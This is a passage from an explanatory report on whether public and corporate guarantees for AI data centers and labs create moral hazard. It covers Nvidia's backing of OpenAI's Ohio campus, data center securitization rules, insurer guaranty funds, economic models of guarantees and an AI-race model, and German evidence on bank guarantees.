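Nvidia can afford a loss like this today. It earned $59.7 billion in the quarter that ended in July, so the full $105 billion would take less than two quarters of profit. Nvidia would lose the full amount only if OpenAI defaulted on every phase and SB Energy recovered almost nothing. Nvidia argues that its chips are so widely used that another AI company, cloud provider or business could take over the campus. That is plausible if OpenAI fails because a rival beats it, since the rival would need computing power.

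A general fall in demand for AI would be much worse. Nvidia would struggle to find new tenants, and its profits would already be shrinking. Kress expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. Nvidia also held about $94 billion of shares and similar investments in other companies at the end of July, many of which could lose value too. Commentary by The State of AI calls the assumption that the campus would find a new use "the whole structure" of the deal. More guarantees from Nvidia would not spread this risk, because a slump would weaken all of them at once.

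### The SEC letter on data center bonds

Once a data center has tenants, its owner can borrow from many investors through a securitization. A special-purpose vehicle that owns one or more data centers sells bonds and repays them from the rent. The owner can use the money from the bond sale to pay off construction loans or build more data centers.

Securitization can create another kind of moral hazard, because a company that sells every part of a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower repays. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators adopted a risk retention rule, which requires those who sell certain debt to investors to keep part of its risk, usually 5 percent. The rule also restricts selling or hedging that part.

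The law firm Latham & Watkins asked SEC staff for guidance, and on July 29, 2026, the staff agreed that the rule does not apply to data center securitizations. The firm's *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) explains that the legal definition of an asset-backed security requires "self-liquidating" assets, which turn into cash within a limited time under their own terms. A mortgage does this as the borrower repays it, but a data center's owner still has a building to rent or sell when a lease ends. The same reasoning exempts these securitizations from some disclosure requirements and from a ban on certain conflicts of interest.

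Latham says the companies that sponsor these securitizations typically keep 30 percent or more of the risk, so requiring them to keep at least 5 percent would matter little. The firm has advised on nearly all of these deals since 2018 and benefits from making them easier, but the argument is reasonable. If a sponsor sells $700 million of bonds against a $1 billion data center and the building's value falls by $200 million, the sponsor's $300 million stake absorbs the whole loss. If the sponsor had kept only a $50 million first-loss stake, investors would lose the other $150 million.

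Sponsors may keep smaller stakes in future, because competition for deals could push the usual 30 percent down and the rule would no longer set a minimum. The percentage can also overstate how much of its own cash a sponsor has in the project. If the data center in the example cost $700 million to build, the bonds would return all of the sponsor's money. If the building's value then fell, the sponsor would lose expected profit rather than its own cash.

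The letter gives investors no claim on taxpayers. It may weaken the incentives of the companies that package data center debt, but the sponsors and the bond investors still bear any loss.

### From private credit to state guaranty funds

Life insurers are among those investors, which links data center debt to a safety net created by state law. The insurers sell annuities, which pay savers a regular income, and invest the savers' money in bonds and loans. Some of that money goes into private credit, which is loans that investment firms arrange outside banks and public bond markets.

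Several of the investment firms that arrange these loans also own life insurers. In August 2026, Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to create what Brookfield describes as the first global platforms for financing computing equipment. The companies aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Apollo owns the annuity seller Athene, KKR owns Global Atlantic, and Brookfield's insurance business owns American Equity. The memorandums and the $500 billion target don't show how much AI debt these insurers hold or will buy. But a firm that both arranges loans and manages an insurer's money has a ready buyer for its loans, and so has a reason to be less strict about their quality.

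If a data center loan goes bad, the insurer's shareholders bear the loss first. Policyholders are at risk only if the insurer's total investment losses use up its capital. State regulators can then take control of the company, and each state's guaranty association protects local policyholders up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. Someone with a $400,000 annuity might recover only part of the remaining $150,000 from the insurer's remaining assets.

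Guaranty associations generally raise the money by charging other insurers after an insurer fails. Many states then let those insurers subtract the charges from their state taxes over several years. If insurers paid $100 million and could subtract 20 percent of it from their taxes each year for five years, the state would lose $20 million a year. Taxpayers would eventually cover the full $100 million, although the insurers would go without some of that money in the meantime.

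Like deposit insurance, this protection gives savers less reason to ask what an insurer does with their money. The effect is probably weaker than at a bank, because state laws generally forbid insurers from advertising the protection and savers often pay a penalty for leaving an annuity early. The cost to taxpayers would also be small compared with the original losses, because insurers' capital absorbs losses first and the associations cover only part of what remains.

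### Losses that could reach the public

At PORTS-Pike, public money is most clearly at risk in the power supply, because Japanese public institutions are financing the gas plant. Nvidia's guarantee may protect them, since it covers some power and transmission costs and could help keep money flowing to the plant if OpenAI stopped paying. SB Energy and SoftBank have also promised to invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid through a partnership with the utility AEP Ohio. Ratepayers could still face costs if the companies failed to pay and regulators let the utility recover the difference.

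The public bears other losses because governments have already agreed to lend money or because existing laws require it to. These include defaults on Energy Department loans, power plant costs that regulators add to household bills, and the tax deductions for insurers. Public pension funds can also lose money if they hold technology shares or private credit. Their members are often legally entitled to fixed benefits, so taxpayers may have to make up a shortfall.

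Most of the remaining losses, including those on hyperscalers' bonds, Nvidia's guarantees and neoclouds' loans, would fall on taxpayers only if the US government carried out a rescue. No contract described here obliges it to do so. PORTS-Pike lies partly on federal land, and the Energy and Commerce departments are helping to develop it, but that does not make the government responsible for OpenAI's rent.

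A government rescue would become more likely if losses spread. If OpenAI failed during a wider slump, Nvidia might have to pay SB Energy while its own sales fell. Nvidia might then be less able to honor its promises to neoclouds, whose lenders include private credit funds and insurers. Officials could decide that supporting one company would cost less than letting the losses spread further.

These contracts shift AI labs' losses mainly to private companies such as Nvidia and Google. The argument that taxpayers already protect the labs from failure therefore depends mostly on whether investors expect a government rescue.

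## What economic models predict about guarantees

In economic models, the effect of a guarantee on risk depends mainly on what lenders can see and on what the owners would lose if the company failed.

### A guarantee as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. Someone who can sell a share for $80 gains $30 if its market price falls to $50, and loses nothing if the price rises. *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (Robert Merton, 1977) showed that a loan guarantee works the same way. If a project turns out to be worth less than its debt, the guarantor in effect buys it for the full amount of the debt. If the project is worth more, the guarantor pays nothing and the owners keep the surplus.

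Economists can price a guarantee with the formula they use for options. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that this formula depends on the value of the underlying asset and on its volatility, or how widely that value may swing. Higher volatility makes a guarantee more expensive because the guarantor pays for bad outcomes and gains nothing from good ones.

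The formula takes the project's risk as given, but moral hazard arises because owners can often choose that risk. Suppose a company plans a $100 billion data center project. Its owners put in $20 billion and borrow the other $80 billion with a full government guarantee and, for simplicity, no interest. Under a careful plan, the company builds in stages as customers sign, and the project is worth $110 billion for certain. Under a fast plan, it builds everything at once, and the project is equally likely to be worth $160 billion if demand arrives or $40 billion if it doesn't.

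| In billions of dollars | Careful plan | Fast plan, demand arrives | Fast plan, demand fails | Fast plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 110 | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| Lenders receive | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Owners keep | 30 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Guarantor pays | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The fast plan is worth $10 billion less on average than the careful plan, but the owners prefer it because they expect $40 billion from it and only $30 billion from the careful plan. The guarantor expects to lose $20 billion. Half of that goes to the owners as their extra gain, and the other half is the value lost by choosing the fast plan. The owners would do even better with a riskier plan. If the fast plan ended at $180 billion or $20 billion, its average value would still be $100 billion, but the owners would expect $50 billion and the guarantor would expect to lose $30 billion.

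Suppose instead that there is no guarantee, and lenders can see which plan the company will follow. They accept a repayment of $80 billion for the careful plan. The fast plan fails half the time, and lenders would then recover only $40 billion, so they demand $120 billion if it succeeds, which brings their average to $80 billion. Under the fast plan, the owners would keep $40 billion half the time, or $20 billion on average, so they choose the careful plan, which still gives them $30 billion. This is the market discipline that the guarantee removed. A government could restore it by charging a fee that rose with the project's risk, but a flat fee would not help, because the owners would pay it under either plan.

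The size of the owners' stake also matters. If they put in $40 billion and borrowed $60 billion, they would expect $50 billion from either plan. If they put in any more of the money themselves, they would choose the careful plan even with a full guarantee. The federal energy loans allow the same share of debt as the example, but a utility usually also has a large existing business to lose.

### When lenders cannot see the plan

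Lenders can discipline a company only if they can base their terms on what it does. Suppose the owners in the example can switch plans after they borrow. If lenders asked for $80 billion in repayment, the owners would choose the fast plan. Lenders expect this, so they demand $120 billion. The careful plan is worth only $110 billion and would now leave the owners with nothing, so they choose the fast plan anyway. The company here gambles with or without the guarantee, and the guarantee only moves the $20 billion cost from the owners to the public.

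*Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) models banks that borrow from two kinds of lenders. Some observe a bank's actual risk and charge interest accordingly, while others can only charge for the risk they expect. A guarantee increases risk when enough lenders are well informed, because it removes the discipline they impose, but it can reduce risk when few are. In one simulation, the effect switched direction when interest rates on 38.5 percent of the unguaranteed debt responded to the bank's behavior. That figure depends on the values the economists chose for the model and is not an estimate for real banks.

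A guarantee can reduce risk by making debt cheaper, which leaves the owners more to gain from success. A different $100 billion project, again with $80 billion of debt, might earn $180 billion if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Thorough engineering checks would cost the owners $18 billion and raise the chance of success from 60 to 80 percent, but lenders cannot tell whether the checks are done. Even lenders who trusted the owners to do them would ask for $100 billion if the project succeeded, to cover the remaining risk of failure. That would leave the owners $80 billion after a success, so raising its chance by 20 percentage points would be worth only $16 billion to them, and they would skip the checks. With a guarantee, they would owe only $80 billion and keep $100 billion, so the checks would be worth $20 billion to them and they would pay for them.

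This result disappears if the company can choose how much to borrow. Owners can reassure lenders and get a lower interest rate by putting in more of their own money, but a guarantee gives them less reason to do so. Cordella and colleagues find that banks then borrow more and take more risk, regardless of how much their lenders can see. A rescue that also pays shareholders or managers makes incentives worse in every version of the model, because it insures the people who control the risk.

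The version in which firms choose how much to borrow probably fits AI companies better than the version with fixed debt. Regulators limit how much banks can borrow against each dollar of their owners' money, but no comparable rule covers neoclouds or AI labs. Lenders can set their own limits, though a guarantee gives them less reason to. The fit is weaker for a special-purpose vehicle with one building and a signed lease, because lenders can inspect it fairly easily and its owners have few ways to change course after borrowing.

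### Future profits as a reason for care

The company in the first example has nothing to lose beyond the project itself. Suppose it also had franchise value, in the form of future profits from the rest of its business that it would lose if the project failed. The company would keep all of these profits under the careful plan but would have a 50% chance of losing them under the fast plan. If they exceeded $20 billion, the expected loss would be greater than the extra $10 billion the owners gain from the fast plan, so the owners would choose the careful plan even though the government guarantees all the debt.

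VoxEU credits the economist Michael Keeley with first making this argument about banks, in 1990. The argument suggests that a loan guarantee should do little to make a regulated utility gamble, because a utility has a local monopoly and decades of steady income to protect. A new developer with a single project has much less to lose. A regulator can also create franchise value. Dwyer, Hasman and Samartín (2022) examine a rule that would require bank owners to deposit money with the regulator. The owners would earn income on the deposit while the bank stayed open, but the regulator could use it to repay depositors if the bank failed. In the first example, a deposit of just over $20 billion would be enough to make the owners choose the careful plan.

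If cheaper borrowing under a lasting guarantee added more than $20 billion to the company's franchise value, the company would be as careful as it was without the guarantee. But if every competitor received the same guarantee, competition might force them all to pass the savings on to customers, leaving no extra profit to protect. German savings banks took less risk after they lost their guarantees, so the guarantees seem to have weakened market discipline more than they encouraged care.

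Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, identify a case in which a promised rescue reduces risk. A central bank commits in advance to save banks, but only after certain events, such as a shock to the whole economy. This makes banks more likely to survive and earn future profits, so they have more reason to protect those profits. Levy Yeyati and Cordella call this a "value effect" and show that it can outweigh the moral hazard.

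In the first example, suppose the company's future profits are worth $30 billion, enough to keep the owners careful. If there is also a 40 percent chance that a later recession will bankrupt the company whichever plan it chooses, those profits are worth only $18 billion, and the owners switch to the fast plan. If the government promises to save the company in such a recession, but never after the company's own project fails, the profits are worth $30 billion again and the owners go back to the careful plan.

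For this to work, the government has to tell bad luck from bad choices, which is difficult in the AI industry. A collapse in the price of computing power would look like an outside shock to any single neocloud, but overbuilding by neoclouds could have caused it. A promise to rescue companies from such a collapse would partly insure them against their own decisions.

A careful company can also fail because of someone else's mistakes. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) shows that a rescue which protects banks from one another's failures can encourage prudence, since a bank gains little from being careful if other banks' failures will bring it down anyway. The effect is stronger when the risk of contagion is high and the rescued banks gain little from the bailout. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia's promises could be in a similar position if other companies'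 defaults left Nvidia unable to pay.

Franchise value encourages owners to be careful only if being careful preserves it. That is a reasonable assumption for a utility, whose customers will still be there next year, but a frontier lab may believe it will lose its future profits if a rival builds better models first. If the careful plan in the example also carried a 50 percent chance of losing the company's future profits, no amount of franchise value would make the owners choose it.

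### Soft budget constraints

A government can encourage risk without promising support if companies expect to be rescued. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned companies in socialist economies, which could keep losing money because the state covered their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. A company with a hard budget constraint has to cut costs or close when its money runs out. A manager who expects more money has less reason to control costs or turn down bad projects.

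Such a rescue can look sensible at the time, because the money already spent no longer matters. Suppose a power plant will cost $10 billion and be worth $8 billion, so nobody should start it. If a developer starts it and runs out of money halfway, finishing the plant costs another $5 billion. A government that counts only this remaining cost gains $3 billion by paying it. A developer who foresees the rescue can start the plant anyway, or win approval for it with a cost estimate that is much too low.

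Unlike the guarantee in Merton's model, a soft budget constraint has no stated limit. Both reward gambling, but a soft budget constraint also rewards waste that involves no gamble. The developer of the $10 billion plant, for example, knows from the start that the plant will lose money.

The prediction changes if someone else can finish the project. The government could let the developer go bankrupt and help a new owner buy the half-built plant cheaply. The plant would still open, but the original owners would lose their investment, so they would have no reason to start the project. Data centers and power plants can be sold this way, so the government can more easily save the asset without saving the company. A frontier lab is harder to transfer because much of its value lies in researchers who can leave.

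### Collective moral hazard

A government may let one company fail but rescue many that get into trouble at the same time. Farhi and Tirole (2012) show in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* how this can encourage companies to take the same risks at the same time. The banks in their model choose how much cash to keep for a crisis, and keeping more means investing less. In a crisis, a bank's project needs more money, and a bank without enough cash has to shrink unless it can borrow cheaply.

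The government can help by lowering borrowing costs for everyone, for example by cutting interest rates or guaranteeing many companies' debts. This does some damage no matter how many companies need help, because low borrowing costs also fund bad projects and the rescue makes people less likely to believe the government next time. Suppose the damage is $50 billion and the rescue is worth $10 billion for each company it saves. The government will not act if three companies are in trouble, but it will if eight are.

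Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. If every company expects the government to stay out, they all keep enough cash to get through a crisis, and the government has no reason to step in. If they all expect a rescue, they keep no cash and invest more, and the government has little choice but to rescue them when the crisis comes. In the second case, Farhi and Tirole write, "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," because a cautious company earns less than its competitors and gains nothing from its caution.

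The banks in the model also choose to fail at the same time when they can. Ordinary finance theory predicts the opposite, since investors value a company that does well when others do badly. Breaking up large banks does not help, because ten small banks with the same exposure create the same pressure for a rescue as one big one. It could help if a large bank's failure did more damage per dollar invested or attracted more political attention.

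AI labs, neoclouds and data center developers share a large risk because they all depend on demand for AI. They would share it even if no one expected a rescue, so their common exposure is not evidence of collective moral hazard. But the theory suggests that if several overconfident companies build too much, a rescue becomes more likely, which gives companies with more sober forecasts more reason to copy them. Developers who plan to replace short-term construction loans with bonds are especially exposed to a sudden rise in borrowing costs, the weakness that the model describes.

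In the model, the problem disappears if the government can commit to not rescuing banks, or if it would gain too little from a rescue to attempt one. Requiring every bank to hold enough cash also solves it, since none would then need help. Identifying every bank in trouble and paying only those would not solve it, because each bank would expect a rescue even if it were the only one in trouble, and none would keep any cash.

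### The economic case for public underwriting

A guarantee can make owners less careful and still do more good than harm, if private investors would otherwise build too little. Investors may build too little when some of a project's benefits go to people who do not pay for it. For example, the first company to build a new type of reactor learns what it costs and which parts cause trouble, and later builders can use those lessons for free. Suppose the first reactor costs $10 billion and earns $9 billion, while its lessons save later builders $3 billion. Investors would lose $1 billion, so they refuse to build it, even though its total benefits of $12 billion exceed its cost.

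Sharing the losses suits the first reactor well, because later builders learn from it even if it loses money. A grant of just over $1 billion would also get it built, and would leave the owners bearing more of their own losses. If the reactor would be built anyway, neither form of support adds anything. The case is weaker for a familiar gas plant, because later builders learn much less from it.

Private markets also struggle to insure extreme risks. An insurer can cover factory fires because only a few factories burn each year, and premiums from the rest cover the losses. A collapse in demand for AI would hit most data centers at once and could bankrupt the insurer just as its customers needed it. A government can borrow in a slump and spread the cost over many taxpayers and years. Some extreme risks come from government actions, such as a new administration canceling a permit. Companies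 have little control over these actions, so insuring against them should not make companies much more careless.

Farhi and Tirole accept a version of this argument. If savers cannot promise today to supply money in a future crisis, a government commitment to supply it can improve on what the market provides. But they expect a government that decides during the crisis to provide too much. Public insurance also has the drawback that taxpayers take on the market risk.

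The argument that applies most directly to AI infrastructure is about coordination. A power company does not want to build a plant for data centers that may never open, and a data center developer has the same worry about power that may never arrive. Suppose each would gain $2 billion if both built, but would lose $5 billion by building alone. Each may wait for the other. If the government promises to cover the power company's potential $5 billion loss, the company can start building. The developer sees that power is coming and builds too, so the government pays nothing.

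Private contracts can often serve the same purpose as a government guarantee, as Microsoft's did for the Crane nuclear plant. Public backing adds more when the eventual customers are not yet known or might not be able to pay. It is cheap only if the expected demand appears; otherwise, the government pays the $5 billion and the power plant stands idle. Regulated utilities have their own reason to accept optimistic demand forecasts because they earn a return on what they build.

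These arguments support backing for power plants and grids more than for AI labs. Others can also benefit from a lab's research without paying for it, so private investors might spend too little on it. But labs also impose risks on outsiders, so they may already be doing too much. Whether a guarantee for a lab would help depends on whether these benefits or risks are larger, and the financial models do not include the danger from AI itself.

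### A race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The model contains no loans, investors or guarantees, so any conclusion from it about public finance is an inference.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

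A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. The teams settle where these two effects balance. If none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, then with *n* teams the result is

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, lowers the two-team chance to zero. Doubling μ does the same, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If the two teams learn how capable they both are, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to rush. These percentages depend on the scales the model uses, so only the direction of each change is informative.

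A guarantee could change the number of teams in the race. Cheaper power or computing might keep a weaker lab competing, which would usually increase the danger, while support for only one or two companies might drive others out. But if teams know their own capability and not their rivals', and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

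Public support could also raise μ if extra computing power widened the gaps between labs, or lower it if cheap computing helped weaker labs catch up.

The effect on enmity depends on who receives the money. If a lab's owners and leaders expected to keep something after losing the race, a rival's success would hurt them less. If the losing team kept a quarter of the value of winning, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.75, and the chance of disaster with two teams would fall from 50 to 33 percent. But if governments backed labs to beat another country, enmity might rise.

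Although government protection against commercial defeat could make labs more cautious, protection against the consequences of a disaster could make them more reckless. In the model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the one that caused it. If the winning team instead kept a fifth of the value of success after causing a disaster, the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. An expected rescue might provide both kinds of protection, if investors thought the government would save an important lab whatever had gone wrong. A loan guarantee for a data center does not directly provide either.

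All of these predictions assume that less safety means a better chance of winning. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in practice. A lab whose models don't follow instructions or leak customers' data will struggle to sell them, with or without a guarantee. Competition would then encourage such safety work, but it could still discourage precautions against rare disasters that customers never see.

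## What happened to bank risk when guarantees were added or removed

Nobody can yet compare AI companies that have public guarantees with similar ones that don't, so the best evidence comes from banks. The effect is hard to isolate even for banks, because governments usually extend guarantees in a crisis, when banks' risks are changing anyway. In 2001, however, Germany agreed to end a guarantee in a calm period and for legal reasons.

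### Germany's savings banks

Until 2001, German governments guaranteed two kinds of publicly owned bank. Savings banks take local deposits and lend to households and small businesses. Landesbanken are larger regional banks, owned by the states and the savings banks, that lend to bigger companies and rely much more on bond markets. Private banks complained to the European Commission that the guarantees were illegal state aid, and a deal on July 17, 2001, ended them. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, note that the deal came as a surprise, which left the banks little time to adjust beforehand. During a long transition, existing debts kept their guarantee, and until July 2005 the banks could sell new guaranteed bonds that matured by the end of 2015.

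In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) studied 452 German savings banks and 877 other German banks that the public guarantee had never covered, using data from 1996 to 2006. They found that the savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers after 2001, but the other banks did not.

In a 2012 draft, Gropp and colleagues estimated that the average business borrower's credit score rose by 7.7 percent after savings banks lost their guarantee. The score combines five ratios from a company's accounts, including profits and retained earnings relative to assets, and a higher score means a lower risk of default. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent, or about €102,000, and borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest. Savings banks were therefore charging safer customers more, which suggests that they had charged too little for risk while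 they had the guarantee.

Houben (2014), who summarized the published article for the CFA Institute, reports that all three changes went in the same direction. The interest estimate is the least reliable of the three. Gropp and colleagues put it at 0.46 points in their 2010 draft, while their estimates for credit scores and loan sizes were almost the same as in 2012.

These three estimates compare savings banks' customers before and after 2001, because the economists had no data on other banks' customers. Savings banks' borrowers became safer even though Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which should have made the average loan applicant riskier. But banks often become cautious in a recession whether or not they have just lost a guarantee.

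As a check, Gropp and colleagues divided the savings banks by how risky their borrowers had been before 2001. Borrowers' average credit scores rose by 0.29 at the riskier banks and 0.08 at the safer ones, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged the extra risk. Some of that gap could be chance, since banks with unusually weak borrowers in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next.

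The researchers compared savings banks with other banks by measuring how far each was from insolvency. They added a bank's average return on assets to its equity as a share of assets, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a 1 percent average return, 5 percent equity and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points scores 30, because its return would have to fall 30 standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. The table shows averages from the 2010 draft, with the scores converted from logarithms.

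| | Savings banks, 1995–2000 | Savings banks, 2001–2006 | Other banks, 1995–2000 | Other banks, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from insolvency (higher is safer) | 24 | 40 | 71 | 37 |
| Standard deviation of return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Loans per bank | €540 million | €510 million | €600 million | €750 million |

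Savings banks had been much riskier than the other banks, but after 2001 the two groups were about equally risky. However, more than half of the relative change in the insolvency measure came from the other banks getting worse. If the recession would have hurt those banks more than savings banks even with the guarantee in place, the comparison exaggerates the guarantee's effect. The other banks may also have taken on some of the risky customers that savings banks dropped, in which case removing the guarantee partly shifted risk between banks.

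Gropp and colleagues attribute the savings banks' caution to market discipline. Savings banks reduced their uninsured debt from about 36 percent of assets to 32 percent and replaced it with equity and insured deposits, while the other banks' reliance on uninsured debt did not change. The extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds also rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, in the weeks around the announcement. This rise is puzzling because the bonds they studied were already trading before the announcement and kept their guarantee.

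The savings banks' borrowers had already become safer between 2001 and 2003, before the banks' own support fund announced in December 2003 that it would charge riskier members more. This timing helps to rule out the higher charges as the reason the banks became more careful.

### Opposite findings from the same event

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the same change and concluded that it led savings banks to take more risk. Savings banks' funding costs rose because the Landesbanken were paying more for their own funding and passed part of the increase on through the network of public banks, not because creditors had started to watch savings banks more closely. The higher costs reduced savings banks' future profits, so they had less to lose by taking risks.

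Both studies could be partly right, since they use different comparisons. Körner and Schnabel showed that funding costs rose more at savings banks whose Landesbank had its credit rating cut more. Losing the guarantee might have made savings banks more careful as a group, while higher funding costs might have led the worst-affected ones to take more risk.

The evidence conflicts on this narrower point too. Gropp and colleagues reported in their VoxEU column that savings banks tied to a riskier Landesbank reduced their risk more than other savings banks did. One reason to take Körner and Schnabel's account seriously is that savings banks got most of their money from insured depositors, who had little reason to monitor them before or after 2001. The German government's economic advisers similarly argued in 2004 that the change should not directly affect savings banks.

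The Landesbanken themselves clearly took more risk. Fischer and colleagues examined 1,578 large loans made to German companies between 1997 and 2008 and compared each borrower's credit score with the average for German companies. Before the deal, Landesbanken and other banks lent to similar borrowers. Afterward, the average score of Landesbanken's borrowers fell from 0.10 below the national average to 0.63 below, while that of other banks' borrowers stayed 0.24 below. Landesbanken also charged these weaker companies less, lowering their interest rates by 0.54 percentage points relative to other banks' rates.

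The change was largest at the four Landesbanken with the most to lose, which faced rating cuts of at least four steps. After the deal, their borrowers' scores were 0.39 lower than those of the other Landesbanken's borrowers, though the two groups had been similar before. The Landesbanken kept a larger share of each loan after 2001, so they were not simply passing the risk to other lenders. Companies that switched to a Landesbank from another bank also had weaker accounts than companies that did not switch.

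Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the four-year transition. The deal immediately reduced the Landesbanken's franchise value, because their funding would become more expensive after 2005. But until then they could still sell guaranteed bonds, whose buyers had no reason to care what the banks did with the money.

Suppose a bank can make some loans that would add €30 million to its average profit but carry a 10 percent chance of bankrupting it. If its future profits are worth €400 million, the expected loss from bankruptcy is €40 million, so it turns the loans down. If the announcement cuts the value of those profits to €250 million, the expected loss falls to €25 million and the bank makes the loans. Unprotected lenders could prevent this by charging the bank for their own risk. If they charged €20 million more, the bank would gain only €10 million from the loans, less than the expected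 loss. During the transition, the bank's future profits were already worth less, but its lenders were still protected and had little reason to charge for the risk.

The Landesbanken used the transition to sell far more bonds, and those expecting the largest losses of franchise value increased their sales the most. Some also sought risk outside ordinary lending. Seven sponsored an average of 7 percent of the world's asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that financed mortgage securities and other assets.

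The Landesbanken are therefore weak evidence that guarantees make banks safer. They took the extra risk partly with guaranteed money, so ordinary moral hazard contributed to it, along with the loss of future profits. They also remained large and state-owned, so investors could still expect a rescue. Savings banks had the same transition but relied less on bonds, which gave them less opportunity to build up guaranteed funding. With average assets of €1.8 billion, they were also too small for investors to count on a rescue.

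Germany's experience suggests that announcing the end of a guarantee years in advance is dangerous, and Fischer and colleagues advise governments against long transitions. The German evidence is inconclusive on whether removing a guarantee makes a bank more careful.

Guarantees can also do damage even when banks don't gamble. *Public Bank Guarantees and Allocative Efficiency* (2020), a later study matching banks with their borrowers, found that unproductive companies received larger loans and invested more while guarantees were in place. They also survived longer as customers, and fewer companies across the economy went bankrupt. The banks' customers were stable partly because nobody forced the weak ones to close, so a low failure rate can be a drawback of a guarantee as well as a benefit.

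### Banks that expect a rescue

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) estimates how likely each German bank was to be rescued if it got into trouble, including banks that never did. Comparing rescued banks with other banks instead would show that rescued banks were riskier, because only banks in trouble need rescuing.

They first used data on banks in distress to estimate how regional politics and other factors affected the chance of a rescue. They then used those estimates to predict every bank's chance of rescue, and tested whether banks with a higher chance were more likely to get into trouble. The method depends on the assumption that regional politics affects rescues but has no direct effect on how much risk banks take.

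A bank whose expected chance of rescue was one standard deviation above average had a 9.4 percent probability of distress, compared with 6.6 percent for a bank one standard deviation below average. That is an increase of 2.8 percentage points, or more than 40 percent.

The data, described in Dam and Koetter's 2011 working paper, cover all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8 percent were in distress. Most of these received new capital, and the rest merged with healthier banks. The capital came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, so a rescue can cause moral hazard even without taxpayers' money.

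The assumption about politics may not hold, because politicians who help rescue a local bank may also influence its lending. The study also counts a bank as distressed only if it receives support or merges, so a region that readily supports its banks might record more distress without having riskier banks. But Dam and Koetter found similar results with other measures of risk, so this problem is less likely to explain the whole effect.

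They also tested whether supervisors could weaken the link between expected rescues and risk. Measures aimed directly at a bank's management, such as dismissing managers, weakened it. Penalties had a smaller effect, and warnings had none. Restrictions on a bank's business may have reduced its risk in general but did not weaken the effect of an expected rescue. This fits the idea that moral hazard depends on what the people in charge expect to lose, since a manager who may be fired has a reason to avoid trouble even if the bank will survive it.

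When the US government rescued banks in the 2008 financial crisis, many banks applied for public capital but only some received it. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compared approved applicants with rejected ones. Banks that got the money then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. They mostly took this extra risk within the same asset categories, so the ratios that regulators use to judge whether a bank has enough capital improved even as the banks became more likely to fail.

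A bank could do this because US rules at the time generally required the same capital for loans to strong and weak companies. A lender that limits an AI company's debt could face a similar problem, because a neocloud might keep its ratio of debt to assets unchanged while replacing reliable tenants with start-ups that pay higher rent.

The American result is surprising because the new government capital should, by itself, have given the banks a larger cushion against losses. One possible explanation is that approval signaled which banks the government would save again. But the program began during a crisis, and officials did not choose banks at random, so differences between approved and rejected applicants could explain some of the change.

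### Effects on unprotected rivals

A guarantee can also change the behavior of companies that don't have one. Several US states insured bank deposits in the early twentieth century, before the federal government did. The insurance covered only some of the banks in each state, so Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski could compare neighboring banks in *Stealing Deposits* (2019). Insured banks competed aggressively for their uninsured neighbors' deposits and took more risk, especially when crop prices soared during the First World War. Before the insurance, depositors had limited these banks' risk-taking by moving their money.

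Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Banks without Parachutes*, predict from theory that guaranteeing one bank leads its unprotected rivals to take more risk. A bank that expects a rescue expands by offering depositors higher interest rates. Its rivals have to match those rates, so they earn less on each loan. With lower future profits at stake, they have less to lose by gambling. The guarantee could make the protected bank itself either more or less careful.

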